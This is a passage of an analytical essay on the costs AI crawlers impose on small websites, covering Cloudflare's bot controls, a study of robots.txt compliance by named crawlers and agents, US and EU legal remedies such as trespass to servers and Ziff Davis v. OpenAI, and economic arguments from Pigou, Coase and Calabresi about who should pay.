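Site owners had little say in the result. Within fourteen months, Cloudflare introduced one set of defaults, announced a second and replaced the second with a third. It also changed the meaning of "Block", which had not affected Googlebot before but could now remove a site from Google. By late November, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, the controls had a new name and separate settings for the most common personal agents. Even an owner who set up a site and left it alone would have had to follow these announcements to know what the settings did.

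Cloudflare also earns money from the companies it blocks, including OpenAI, which pays it for hints about page changes. Southern reports that Prince suggested sites may charge agents less if the agents explain why they are visiting. Cloudflare designed AI Index, its subscription service for AI developers, so that site owners could charge through Pay Per Crawl. These services can help owners too. But because Cloudflare earns from transactions between sites and AI companies, it gains more from paid crawling than from an end to crawling, and it gets no such income from a site that only wants to be left alone.

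Chowdhury adds that Cloudflare, which publishes the best-known measurements of AI crawling, also sells the remedy. This means Cloudflare chooses what to measure, though it doesn't make the crawl-to-refer ratios wrong. The ratios are more relevant to the complaints of sites that sell advertising than to those of sites that struggle with the cost of serving crawlers.

Cloudflare's power to decide which bots are acceptable also affects other crawlers. Its basic bot protection now blocks unverified bots by default, and Cloudflare won't verify a bot that reproduces pages in full. Web archives exist to do this, so the rule could make their work harder unless Cloudflare makes exceptions. Lee and Becker themselves worry that a system built on identified, trusted operators may not work for people who can't risk being identifiable.

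An owner can leave the free plan at any time, and the site will keep working. But it will lose Cloudflare's blocks, so crawlers will reach the origin server directly, as they did when the motorhome forum got its bill.

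## Whether a site owner can refuse crawlers or recover the cost in court

An owner who leaves Cloudflare can still tell crawlers to stay away in robots.txt, and can sue a company that ignores the request. Several of the best-known AI crawlers obey a complete ban. Suing is much less promising, because American courts may award money for harm to a server but usually not for the hours an owner spends defending it, and those hours are often a small site's largest burden.

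### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues logged 3.9 million requests to 36 of Duke University's websites between 12 February and 29 March 2025. On one busy site, they also tested four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The original file disallowed only three minor parts of the site. The second had a rule that every bot should wait 30 seconds between requests. The third disallowed all but one section and the fourth disallowed the whole site, both with exceptions for eight bots, including Googlebot.

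To measure compliance with the delay, the researchers counted how many of the gaps between a bot's requests lasted at least 30 seconds. For the third file, they counted requests for the open section or robots.txt as compliant. Under the full ban, they counted only requests for robots.txt as compliant.

| Average compliance | 30-second delay | One section open | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 91% | 13% | 100% |
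| Training crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Search-ranking companies' crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Ordinary search engines | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Automated browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |

These averages combine very different crawlers. Under the full ban, OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler all scored 100%. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 3%, and ByteDance does not promise that it will obey. Apple promises that Applebot will obey, but it scored 4%. Applebot may have been following Apple's stated policy, because this file allowed Googlebot, and Apple says Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot.

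Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter, but many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the delay rule was introduced. Compared with their behaviour under the original file, 6 of the 27 bots in the study's significance tests complied significantly more under the delay rule, and 12 did under the full ban. Compliance with the full ban may have been higher because it followed two weeks in which most of the site was already closed, which gave crawlers that were slow to reread the file more time to pick up the restrictions.

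The motorhome forum's rule against GPTBot may also have seemed to do nothing because the crawler was slow to reread robots.txt. On three other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers and agents checked the file at least once a week, and the forum's whole bill built up in about two weeks.

The scores cover only bots that gave a recognisable name, which made 317,532 of the 761,956 visits in the study. People made some of the other visits, and scrapers posing as people made an unknown number. Robots.txt is therefore worth using against the large AI companies' named crawlers, but it would have done little to stop the traffic that overwhelmed PatronView or the library at Chapel Hill.

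### Agents that never open the file

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. In tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's agent had read the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. They saw no requests for the file from OpenAI's agent, ChatGPT-User, and none that they could attribute to xAI's. Their test sites allowed all crawlers, so the tests did not measure whether the agents would obey a ban.

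OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each fetch. In the Duke study, ChatGPT-User complied 100% with the full ban, so OpenAI has probably changed its practice since early 2025. A rule that a site owner added against ChatGPT-User back then may no longer keep it out.

Refusing the request at the server worked better. When the researchers' server replied that a page was forbidden or didn't exist, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents stopped after 1 request, while xAI's made between 4 and 14. When the server instead reported an internal error, OpenAI's agent sent 3 to 8 requests for a single question, while Anthropic's still stopped after 1.

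### Trespass to a server

Trespass to chattels is the American legal claim that best fits the cost of serving crawlers. A chattel is a movable possession, such as a horse, a car or a server. The owner must prove that someone intentionally interfered with the chattel and caused harm, whereas trespass to land doesn't require proof of damage.

The leading case on crawlers began in 1999. Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, ran a website that searched many auction sites at once. eBay wanted it to query eBay only when a user searched, which would have put less load on eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge preferred to crawl the listings in advance and build its own database. When talks over a licence failed, eBay blocked 169 IP addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers, which hid where its requests came from.

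In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Whyte ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's site until the trial. The crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, which was at most 1.11% of the requests eBay received by Bidder's Edge's estimate and up to 1.53% by eBay's. Whyte reasoned that a server is private property even if the public may visit it, and eBay had told robots to stay away. eBay couldn't show that it had lost customers because of the crawling, but Bidder's Edge was using capacity that eBay was entitled to keep for itself.

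Whyte gave more weight to what would happen if other companies did the same. This crawler made 1.53% of the requests eBay received, so 65 like it would have made about as many as eBay received in total. Whyte thought California law didn't require eBay to wait for such a disaster before going to court. The same reasoning would suit a site visited by dozens of crawlers that each cause little trouble alone.

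eBay's claim for money was weaker. It estimated its damages at $45,323 to $61,804 over ten months, or roughly 0.15 to 0.2 cents per request, by charging Bidder's Edge a proportional share of the cost of its whole system. Whyte objected that an owner can recover only actual damages, and that eBay hadn't shown any extra spending caused by the crawler. An owner on a flat-rate hosting plan would face the same objection.

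### What counts as harm

Three years later, the Supreme Court of California, in *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003), made harm to the computer itself an explicit requirement. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over 21 months. Some employees spent time trying to block the messages, and others spent time discussing them. But the computers worked normally, and Intel offered no evidence that the emails had slowed them or added to the cost of running them. The court ruled against Intel because lost working time, including the time spent on blocking, was not an injury to its computers.

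The court didn't reject the eBay decision. It said the earlier crawler cases rested partly on how crawling could affect a site's computers, especially if others started crawling the site too. Since *Hamidi*, however, an owner in California has had to show that a crawler harmed the server or threatened to.

A site owner who sues over the load that scraping puts on a server needs to support the claim with specific facts. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the social media company X sued Bright Data, which scrapes websites and sells both the data and access to proxy networks. X said that scraping reduced its server capacity but gave no facts to support this. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in May 2024, noting that a scraper may even burden a server less than a browser does, because it can fetch one file where a browser needs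 dozens.

X later said that scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of its total traffic, but 10 to 20% at some moments and 99% of the requests to some parts of the site. It said they requested rarely viewed material that wasn't in its cache and occasionally caused server failures. X said it needed 10 to 20% more server capacity because of them, costing over $100 million a year. Judge Alsup allowed the trespass claim to proceed in November 2024 (*X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*).

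Bright Data argued that X's new servers worked well, so nothing had harmed them. Alsup answered that the harm was to the old servers, and that the money spent on new ones was a "one-to-one measure" of it. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so X still had to prove its figures. But its account closely resembles what happened at Wikimedia and kernel.org.

### A $150 bill and fifty lost hours

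A photography forum's host might charge it $150 for crawler traffic above its data allowance, even if the pages never slow down. The bill for a wiki on a flat-rate server wouldn't change, but its owner might spend 50 hours reading logs and writing rules to block crawlers. At $30 an hour, that time would be worth $1,500.

The forum's owner has the better claim, even though the loss is a tenth as large, because the crawler caused a specific extra charge, which neither eBay nor Intel could show. The claim could still fail, because a court might decide that the charge cost the owner money without harming the server. The forum may also share a machine that belongs to the hosting company. eBay and Intel sued over their own computers, and a customer who only rents space may have trouble claiming possession of the server. If the owner wins, the damages are likely to be $150 at most.

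The wiki's owner would probably recover nothing for the 50 hours, because *Hamidi* excludes time spent on blocking. If crawlers had crashed the wiki, the owner could more easily present the outage as harm, and perhaps the hours spent on repairs too. But a court might value the outage at the price of renting a similar server, which for three days at $4 a month is 40 cents. An owner who rented a larger server for an extra $20 a month could use Alsup's reasoning to claim that expense, but an owner who avoided it by writing better rules could not claim for the work.

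Neither claim would cover the cost of a lawsuit. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, and a lawyer charging $300 an hour would use up the forum's $150 in thirty minutes. A small-claims court, where people can usually appear without a lawyer, is more realistic if the owner knows which company to sue. Tracing a crawler to its company also takes time, and five hours valued at $30 an hour would equal the forum's whole bill.

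When scrapers use household connections, a site owner may be able to trace them only as far as a company that sells proxy access. Bright Data told the court that it had taken pains to protect its customers' identities. An owner could sue the proxy company, as X did, or ask a court to make it name the customer, but either would cost far more than the forum's bill.

A small site might gain more from a court order to stop the crawling than from damages, but the order would also be hard to get. Whyte noted that losses that can be calculated and repaid don't normally justify an order before trial, and a $150 invoice is easy to calculate. eBay based its request for urgent protection on possible losses of profits and customer goodwill, but an unmonetised site has no profits to lose. eBay also had to post a $2 million bond in case the order turned out to be wrong. Read the Docs got its bandwidth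 charge repaid by sending a polite bug report, which costs much less than going to court.

### Robots.txt as a contract

Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, argue that ignoring the file could support other claims. Their most ambitious argument is that the file can create a contract:

1. The owner offers access to the site on the terms in robots.txt.
2. The crawler's operator accepts by sending a program that reads the file and then fetches pages.
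3. Each side gets something of value. The operator gets information, and the owner may get visitors.
4. Because respecting robots.txt is an established custom on the web, its rules can become part of the agreement even if the site's terms of use don't mention them.

If this is right, an operator that fetches a forbidden page breaks the contract. But Chang and He concede that a file closing the whole site makes no offer for the operator to accept. The owners who refuse crawlers most clearly would therefore have no contract to enforce. By their count, 71 of the world's 200 most visited websites have a ban on the whole site.

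The argument also depends on the crawler reading robots.txt. Chang and He rely on *Register.com v. Verio*, an American decision about a company that knew the terms and took the benefit anyway. OpenAI's and xAI's agents don't appear to request robots.txt, so it would be harder to show that either company had accepted its terms. Chang and He also presume that both sides meant to be legally bound, as courts do in commercial dealings, but this presumption suits a hobbyist's forum less well than a shop.

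Courts have given the contract argument limited support. In *Baidu v. Qihoo*, a dispute between two Chinese search companies, a Beijing court treated robots.txt as a one-sided declaration, not a contract. It still held Qihoo responsible, because ignoring an industry custom that Qihoo itself used was a breach of commercial ethics. In the first Bright Data ruling, the judge accepted that a scraper who knew X's terms of use could be bound by them. But X's claim over access to its servers failed because X had shown no damage from that access. An owner who won on the contract would therefore still have to prove a loss.

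Chang and He's other proposal is negligence, the claim that someone carelessly caused foreseeable harm. They want courts to decide that crawler operators owe site owners a duty of care, though they acknowledge there is no direct precedent. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for financial losses that don't follow from injury or property damage, and the forum's bill and the wiki owner's lost hours would probably both count as such losses. The file seems more useful in a trespass case, as evidence that the owner had not agreed to the visit.

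### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

On 15 December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected an attempt to enforce robots.txt through copyright law. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, IGN and Mashable, had accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files. It relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The judge found that robots.txt doesn't control access, comparing it to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

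Ziff Davis had already asked to add allegations that OpenAI publicly encouraged site owners to use robots.txt, found that obeying the file hindered its work, and reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Judge Stein (2025) refused to allow them on 18 December in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Even if the allegations were true, robots.txt was still only a request, because a crawler could reach the pages unless its maker chose to obey the file.

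*Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that these rulings concern the wording of one section of the DMCA. They don't decide whether robots.txt makes a visit unauthorised under trespass law, although scrapers will probably cite them. In the eBay case, Whyte counted eBay's notices to robots as evidence that it had refused permission. Goldman found only 17 American cases that mentioned robots.txt or robot exclusion, so judges have little precedent to follow.

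Ziff Davis also claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that OpenAI had unfairly profited at its expense. The claim concerned OpenAI's use of articles to train its models, not the cost of being crawled. Stein held that federal copyright law displaces such a claim under state law. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he dismissed it with prejudice, so Ziff Davis can't bring it again. The wider litigation continued, and in June 2026 OpenAI was contesting a copyright claim by four news companies, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

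### Why copyright doesn't cover serving costs

Copyright gives authors and other rights holders control over copying, regardless of the load it puts on a server. If a bug makes a crawler download the same photograph a thousand times, the site sends a thousand times as much data, but the crawler's operator still has only one photograph, and a licence to use it would be worth no more than if it had been downloaded once.

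A site owner who pays high serving costs may have no copyright claim, because the owner often doesn't hold the copyright in the site's content. Members took the motorhome forum's photographs, a library's scans may be of books that are out of copyright, and Wikipedia's contributors have already licensed their articles for anyone to copy.

American courts have similarly treated access to a server separately from copying its content. Whyte allowed eBay's trespass claim because the right to keep others off a server differs from the right to stop them copying. In the Bright Data case, X's first complaint about access failed because it alleged too few facts, which X could fix by amending it. Its complaint about the copying and sale of users' posts failed because it conflicted with copyright law. The division isn't completely settled, since another California court had dismissed a similar trespass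 claim against a website that collected information from Ticketmaster, holding that copyright law displaced it.

The European Union gives rights holders a clearer way to refuse. Under Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For online material, the reservation can be machine-readable, and Chang and He consider robots.txt suitable. Scientific research has a separate exception that rights holders can't opt out of. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

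A European owner who holds the rights can therefore object if a company trains on reserved pages. But the reservation covers only text and data mining, so it doesn't stop a crawler from fetching the same pages for another permitted purpose. Neither Article 4 nor the AI Act's rule on reservations makes the operator pay for its crawler's requests, including any sent before it discovers the opt-out.

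The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, lets victims sue over unauthorised access if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. Losses include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, including the owner's time. At $30 an hour, an owner would reach the threshold after 167 hours. However, in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court declined to apply the law to the scraping of public pages. When X added a claim under the Act in 2024, it also alleged that scrapers had opened large numbers of fake accounts to reach material behind a login. An owner who wants to use this law may therefore have to put the site behind a login, which would shut out most of its readers.

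## Who ought to pay: the economic and ethical arguments

Courts offer most small site owners little help, but a company can owe them something even if no court would order it to pay. Whether AI companies owe these owners anything depends partly on what the owners are asking for. A complaint about crawlers may combine several claims, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Cost, value, consent and credit

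An owner may want to be repaid for serving costs (the cost claim) or to be paid for the content's value (the value claim). They may also want to decide who takes the content and for what purpose (the consent claim), or want products that use the content to name its source (the credit claim).

The cost to a site's owner can be unrelated to the value an AI company gets from the site's pages. If a company gets the pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of much of the web, it puts no extra load on the site, but the pages are worth as much to it as if it had crawled them itself. When a faulty crawler downloads the same pages repeatedly, it adds to the owner's bill without giving the company anything new.

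Anyone who pays for a server can claim the cost of crawler traffic, even an owner who never wanted income from the site. The motorhome forum's owner asked OpenAI for $155, although they didn't own the photographs and hadn't tried to sell them.

Such an owner can also make the value claim without contradiction, just as a photographer may let hobbyists use a picture for free and still charge a company. But the owner has lost no sale, so the claim is for a share of the company's gain. The claim is weaker still if other people hold the rights or have already licensed the work for any use. The sums may also be small. In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), Mike Masnick, who writes about technology policy, guesses that the site's 80,000 articles are worth "not very much" to companies that train on billions of items. At two cents an article, the median price that Archer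 and colleagues assumed, crawling the whole set once would bring in $1,600.

Paying site owners would not resolve the objection that crawlers need their consent. DeVault points out that since 2018 SourceHut's terms have allowed automated collection for archives and open-access research but not for profit. A company collecting data for profit would therefore break them even if it offered to pay. But it is difficult to decide how far a consent requirement should reach. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) argues that a legally binding robots.txt would let site owners forbid uses that copyright law deliberately allows, such as repeating facts or quoting fairly.

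The claim to credit is the easiest for a company to meet, and it suits an owner who wanted readers, but a link doesn't reduce a hosting bill. Wikimedia asks for both credit and help with its costs.

### Pigou: taxing the harm

An externality is an uncompensated cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. The British economist Pigou gave the classic account in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He describes a person who, while providing a paid service to a customer, harms other people who have no practical way to obtain compensation. For example, factory smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, and motor cars wear out roads. When an AI company crawls a website to serve its users, the site's owner is the outsider.

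An AI company weighs only its own gains and costs. If a fresh copy of a file is worth a tenth of a cent to the company and costs the website's owner one cent to send, the company will fetch it, even though the two together are worse off. Pigou's remedy is a tax equal to the owner's cost, so that the company has to take that cost into account.

A tax normally goes to the government, which would leave the site owner still paying the costs of crawling. In Pigou's closest example to crawling, Britain taxed petrol and motor cars and spent the proceeds on the roads. A similar charge on crawling could pay for small sites' hosting or defences, much as the commons levy proposed for Wikipedia would support its communities. Pigou also mentions a rule in Britain's National Insurance Act that could make employers or water companies pay for unusually high sickness in a district if their neglect had caused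 it. A similar rule for crawling would charge only operators who crawl carelessly.

Pigou's reasoning counts against a flat tax on every request. He rejected a special tax on income from foreign investments because only some of those investments did harm. He also noted that some activities benefit people who pay nothing for them, such as running a lighthouse, since it is hard to collect a toll from the ships it guides. An archive's crawler and a free website also benefit people who don't pay, so by his logic both deserve a subsidy.

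Pigou also rejected an argument that resembles one of the publishers' complaints. Some writers counted old producers' losses as a social cost of any new invention, which would have meant making railways compensate canals. Pigou answered that buyers gain from lower prices what the old producers lose. A site that loses readers because an AI product answers their questions better is partly in the canals' position. Serving costs are different, because nobody gains when a server repeatedly sends a crawler the same unchanged photograph. The comparison is also imperfect because AI products need people to keep publishing, whereas railways could run without canals.

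*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to data centres' use of water and electricity, lost jobs, and the cost of checking cheaply produced content, and discusses how hard each is to measure. Crawling would be hard to tax for the same reason. A tax office would need to know who sent the requests and each site's costs, which depend on its hosting contract.

### Coase: bargaining over the harm

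In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that economists asked only how to restrain whoever did the harm. Protecting one party harms the other, so he thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

One of Coase's examples is an English case from 1879. A confectioner had used a noisy mortar and pestle for more than sixty years when a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The doctor couldn't listen to patients' chests over the noise, and a court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that if the machinery earned the confectioner more than the noise cost the doctor, the confectioner could still have paid the doctor to put up with it. If the court had decided the other way, the doctor could have offered to pay for quiet. When bargaining costs nothing, the more valuable activity continues whatever the court decides, and the ruling only affects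 who would have to pay.

By the same reasoning, bargaining would have ended the downloads from the motorhome forum. They cost the owner $155, and a thousandth copy of a photograph was worth nothing to OpenAI. If the owner had a right to refuse, OpenAI wouldn't have paid for permission. If OpenAI had a right to crawl, it would have gained by accepting $20 from the owner to stop. Most people would find the second arrangement unfair, but Coase's argument is about efficiency, not fairness. It also assumes the owner can afford to pay.

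Bargaining is never free, however. As *The Problem of Social Cost* explains, someone has to find the other party, tell them the terms, negotiate, write a contract and check that both sides keep it. PatronView's owner couldn't take even the first step, because he never learned who was behind 361,844 addresses. People trade their rights only when the gain exceeds all these costs. Otherwise the rights usually stay where the law first assigned them, even if a different assignment would leave everyone better off.

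Coase therefore compared bargaining with other arrangements, such as one organisation taking over many small decisions or a government setting rules. He suspected that economists overrated regulation, but he thought it could help with something like smoke, which affects too many people for private deals. Another option is to do nothing, if every remedy costs more than it saves. He also wanted economists to study brokers, who bring parties together. Cloudflare does some of this brokering for websites, and Chowdhury proposes that software exchange terms and prices without either side writing an email.

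### A hundred thousand sites at $10 each

Suppose one company's crawler costs 100,000 small sites $10 each, or $1 million in all, and negotiating with one owner costs $50. No owner will spend $50 to avoid a $10 loss. If the company had to negotiate with every owner, it would spend $5 million before paying any of them.

The best outcome depends on what the crawl is worth to the company. The table compares a crawl worth $200,000, or $2 a site, with one worth $3 million, or $30 a site. The net result is the company's gain minus the owners' losses. It excludes the cost of running a payment scheme.

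| Rule | Crawl worth $200,000 | Crawl worth $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| The company may crawl freely | It crawls, for a net loss of $800,000 | It crawls, for a net gain of $2 million |
| The company needs each owner's permission | It doesn't crawl | It doesn't crawl, and the $2 million gain is lost |
| The company pays $10 per site | It doesn't crawl | It crawls, for a net gain of $2 million |

Requiring permission prevents even the valuable crawl, because the company would have to spend at least $60 per site ($50 on negotiation and $10 on compensation) for a crawl worth $30.

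Pigou would recommend the $10 charge, which gives the best result in both columns. Coase would not expect private deals at these prices, and would ask how much the charge costs to administer. For the less valuable crawl, the charge prevents a loss of $800,000, so it is worthwhile only if running it costs less than $8 a site. For the valuable crawl, the company crawls either way, so the charge transfers $1 million without adding to the total. The reason to collect it then is to treat the owners fairly or to give the company an incentive to do less damage.

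Calabresi and Melamed (1972) name these legal arrangements in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, someone may take a thing only if its owner agrees to the price. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage it without the owner's agreement by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. The consent claim calls for a property rule, and the cost claim for a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed also describe rights that the law doesn't allow anyone to sell. DeVault's refusal to sell users' data at any price has a similar effect, though it is his own policy rather than a law.

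Their example is a town that wants to turn 1,000 privately owned plots into a park. The owners value the plots at $8 million in total, and the town's residents value the park at $10 million, so a sale could benefit everyone. But each owner has a reason to hold out for part of the extra $2 million, and if enough do, the price rises above $10 million and the town gets no park. A compulsory purchase at a set price solves this. Holding out is less of a problem with crawling because a company can usually do without any one small site. The $50 cost of negotiating is enough by itself to prevent the deal.

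A set price may not match the owner's actual loss. Calabresi and Melamed admit that a landowner with a sentimental attachment to the land may lose more than its market price. An average payment of $10 would be too much for a site on a flat-rate host and too little for one whose owner spent a weekend restoring it.

### Calabresi: who can avoid the cost most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the aim is to minimize the sum of the harm and the cost of preventing it.

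In the example, suppose the company could prevent the whole $10 harm to each site by making its crawler slow down and check for changes before downloading. If the work costs $300,000, that is $3 a site. An owner who needs an hour to write blocking rules would spend time worth $30 to prevent a $10 loss. The company can therefore prevent the harm more cheaply than the owners can, and if it had to pay for the $1 million in harm, it would fix the crawler instead.

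The answer changes if an owner can get the same protection by switching on a free setting. If this takes two minutes and the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, it costs $1 per site, or $100,000 for all 100,000 sites, a third of what the company would spend. The setting may also work against the crawlers of ten companies, each of which would otherwise have to fix its own. But this assumes that the setting recognises the crawlers and doesn't turn away readers or archives. At PatronView and Chapel Hill, free settings alone were not enough.

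In real cases, too, the cheaper avoider is sometimes the crawler's operator and sometimes the site. At Read the Docs, the operator could have avoided most of the cost by using conditional requests, though a corrected redirect would also have helped. With catalogue filters, the library may be the cheaper avoider, because it knows which combinations only rearrange the same records, while a crawler has to guess. But if the library limits access to those combinations and a scraper keeps changing address to evade the limit, the scraper's operator becomes the cheaper avoider, because it could simply stop.

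When it's unclear who can avoid a cost most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would place it on the party that can most cheaply make a deal with the other side to correct that choice if it's wrong. This favours charging the crawler's operator, which has a list of the sites it crawls and can write to their owners, while the owners often don't know who the operator is.

None of this settles who ought to pay. Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth as a separate reason for choosing a rule. A site owner could be the right person to change a setting and still have a fair claim to be reimbursed for the dollar it cost.

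### Twenty dollars a month and five hours

A defence often costs about the same for a small site as for a large one. The table compares a hypothetical hobbyist, who has 20 hours a month for the site, with a hypothetical publisher, which has ten full-time staff and pays its technician twice the hobbyist's rate. For both, the defence requires a $20 monthly subscription and five hours of work a month.

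| Each month | Hobbyist | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Subscription | $20 | $20 |
| Five hours of work | $150 | $300 |
| Total | $170 | $320 |
| Cost per visit | 8.5 cents | 0.03 cents |
| Share of working time | 25% | 0.3% |

The publisher spends more in total, but the hobbyist pays over 250 times as much per visit and loses a quarter of the time they have for writing, answering members or fixing the site. The publisher can also recover its spending through advertising or subscriptions. Chang and He say more generally that richer organisations can better absorb the costs of scraping or enforce their rights against it.

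The cost of protecting a site from crawlers also depends on the owner's skill. In September 2025, a developer, koverstreet (2025), in *Too many ways to configure networking*, reported switching off a public code site because of AI crawlers until there was time to install Anubis. Another participant in the discussion checked a similar site, found heavy crawling, and installed Anubis in ten minutes, which is $5 of labor at $30 an hour. An owner who has never configured a server might need days or have to hire someone.

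Fixed costs burden small crawler operators in the same way. A large AI company can spread the cost of a contract or a payment system over millions of users, while a university researcher may need the same contract for a single study. This is one of the main objections to making crawlers pay.

### The case for open crawling

Software has always read the public web, and publishing a page without a login invites it to. In *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Bandara, Gore and colleagues trace this to the web's founding principle that any program may request any page without negotiating first. They argue that an AI agent working for a person should have the same access as that person, and that sites should limit how fast it makes requests instead of blocking it. Masnick likewise distinguishes bulk scraping from asking a program to read one page. He uses an AI tool to check his articles against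 their sources, but it will not open stories from the *New York Times* and NBC.

The argument that publishing a page invites automated reading is a good answer to an owner who objects to all such reading, but the invitation has limits. One full copy of the motorhome forum's attachments was about 1.5 GB, which cost about 15 cents at the host's rate. Publishing the photographs plausibly invited a crawler to take that copy, but not the other 999, which made up nearly all of the $155 charge. If ten companies had each taken one copy, the charge would have been about $1.50.

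A second argument is that a simple site costs so little to serve that its owner has no grounds for complaint. The EFF advises owners to serve static files instead of building pages on request. *Thank you, AI* (2026) reports that its author, a developer, did this with a blog in 2018, and that scrapers have not overloaded it. They did cause one outage, when bots kept requesting pages from a code site that no longer existed and the log of millions of failed requests filled the disk. A commenter under Masnick's article goes further and suspects that site owners wasted decades of improvements in computing on inefficient software, without consequences until more crawlers arrived.

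This argument is strong where the pages could be simple files. It is weaker for a forum, a searchable catalogue or a comparison of two versions of a program, which are useful because the server builds them on request. Converting an old site also takes hours of work, which cost more than the data.

Many site owners use AI products. Gray built PatronView with Claude Code, and Masnick edits with AI. They benefit from models that learned from other people's pages, so it would be inconsistent for them to say that no company should ever train on public content. But everyone who uses these products benefits, while only people who run websites bear the cost of serving the crawlers, so using AI gives a site owner no special duty to pay for its data collection.

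The most serious argument concerns crawlers that AI companies don't run. The EFF (2026) lists those used by journalists, researchers who look for security flaws or discrimination, price-comparison tools, and the Internet Archive. Longpre's *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* adds accessibility tools. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* reports that Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles saved by the Archive. Reddit nevertheless told the Archive that it would restrict the Archive's crawler, because it feared that AI companies were taking Reddit posts from the archived copies. Common Crawl, whose data researchers have used for over a decade, is losing access to large parts of the web for similar reasons.

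Techdirt expects these restrictions to benefit the largest companies, because Google, Microsoft and Meta can afford expensive licences while researchers, small businesses and individual users get locked out. The EFF makes the same argument against making Web Bot Auth, the signature method behind Pay Per Crawl, an internet standard. It supports protecting sites from aggressive bots, but warns that site owners could use the standard to admit only approved crawlers and charge them, which would exclude archivists and start-ups that can't pay.

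Merely requiring crawlers to identify themselves can also do harm. EFF's *"Stealth Crawlers" Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026) gives the example of The Markup, a non-profit news site that investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated competitors. The Markup's crawler presented itself as an ordinary Firefox browser to get the same results as shoppers. Amazon could have blocked a crawler that identified itself. The EFF was opposing a New York bill against undisclosed crawlers. As of July 2026, the bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision.

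Supporters of openness disagree about whether crawlers should pay. Creative Commons (2025), the non-profit behind the best-known free licences, accepts that charging crawlers may help some sites keep publishing, but fears that indiscriminate charges would shut out teachers, museums and researchers. In a passage quoted by Reece (2025), it also says hosts and CDNs should not turn on charging systems by default for their customers. Downes, who writes about open education, thinks those dangers make charging a plainly bad idea and doubts that any set of principles would limit them.

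### What an archive would pay

These objections are much stronger against the value claim than against the cost claim. Suppose a researcher wants a million text pages of 100 KB each. Sending them costs $9 at AWS's top rate. Adding a share of the owner's work, at three hours for every 500,000 fetches, raises the price to about $189. If the researcher paid two cents a page for the content, the price would be $20,000. A library could afford the first two prices, but the third would end most unfunded research.

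Even a low price creates work for both sides, and an owner can't bill a crawler that doesn't identify itself. A site could avoid much of this trouble by letting any crawler, identified or not, crawl slowly for free, and asking for identification and repayment only above a certain volume. Investigations like The Markup's could often stay below the limit. Scrapers that spread their requests over a million household connections would also stay below it, so the limit would mainly restrict operators that are already fairly honest.

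The two sides disagree less about cost than about openness. The EFF acknowledges that bots can take sites offline and that some owners can't afford upgrades. Masnick says Techdirt doesn't mind AI crawlers "so long as they don't take down our servers". Both object to remedies that give owners control over all automated reading, but neither argues that a site should have to pay for a crawler's mistakes.

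### Sites that closed without a toll

Site owners reply that parts of the web also close when crawler operators don't pay the costs they cause. The EFF itself expects that some sites may shut down under the load, and several small sites have at least partly done so.

- In November 2025, Makarius (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, announced that the code site of Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, no longer had pages to browse. People can still download the code with a version-control program.
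- In January 2026, the author of *Thank you, AI* gave up a public code server that had run since 2011, because fighting scrapers would have taken up too much spare time.
- *Why you can't access my git frontend* (2026) describes a site running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. Crawlers pushed it from 5% of one processor core to full use of all of them, and pages that had loaded in milliseconds took 30 seconds.
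- In September 2026, Wernick (2026), in *Saying Goodbye to my Git Server's CGit Frontend*, closed the public part of a personal code server after eight years. He moved most of the projects to SourceHut, where he pays for hosting.

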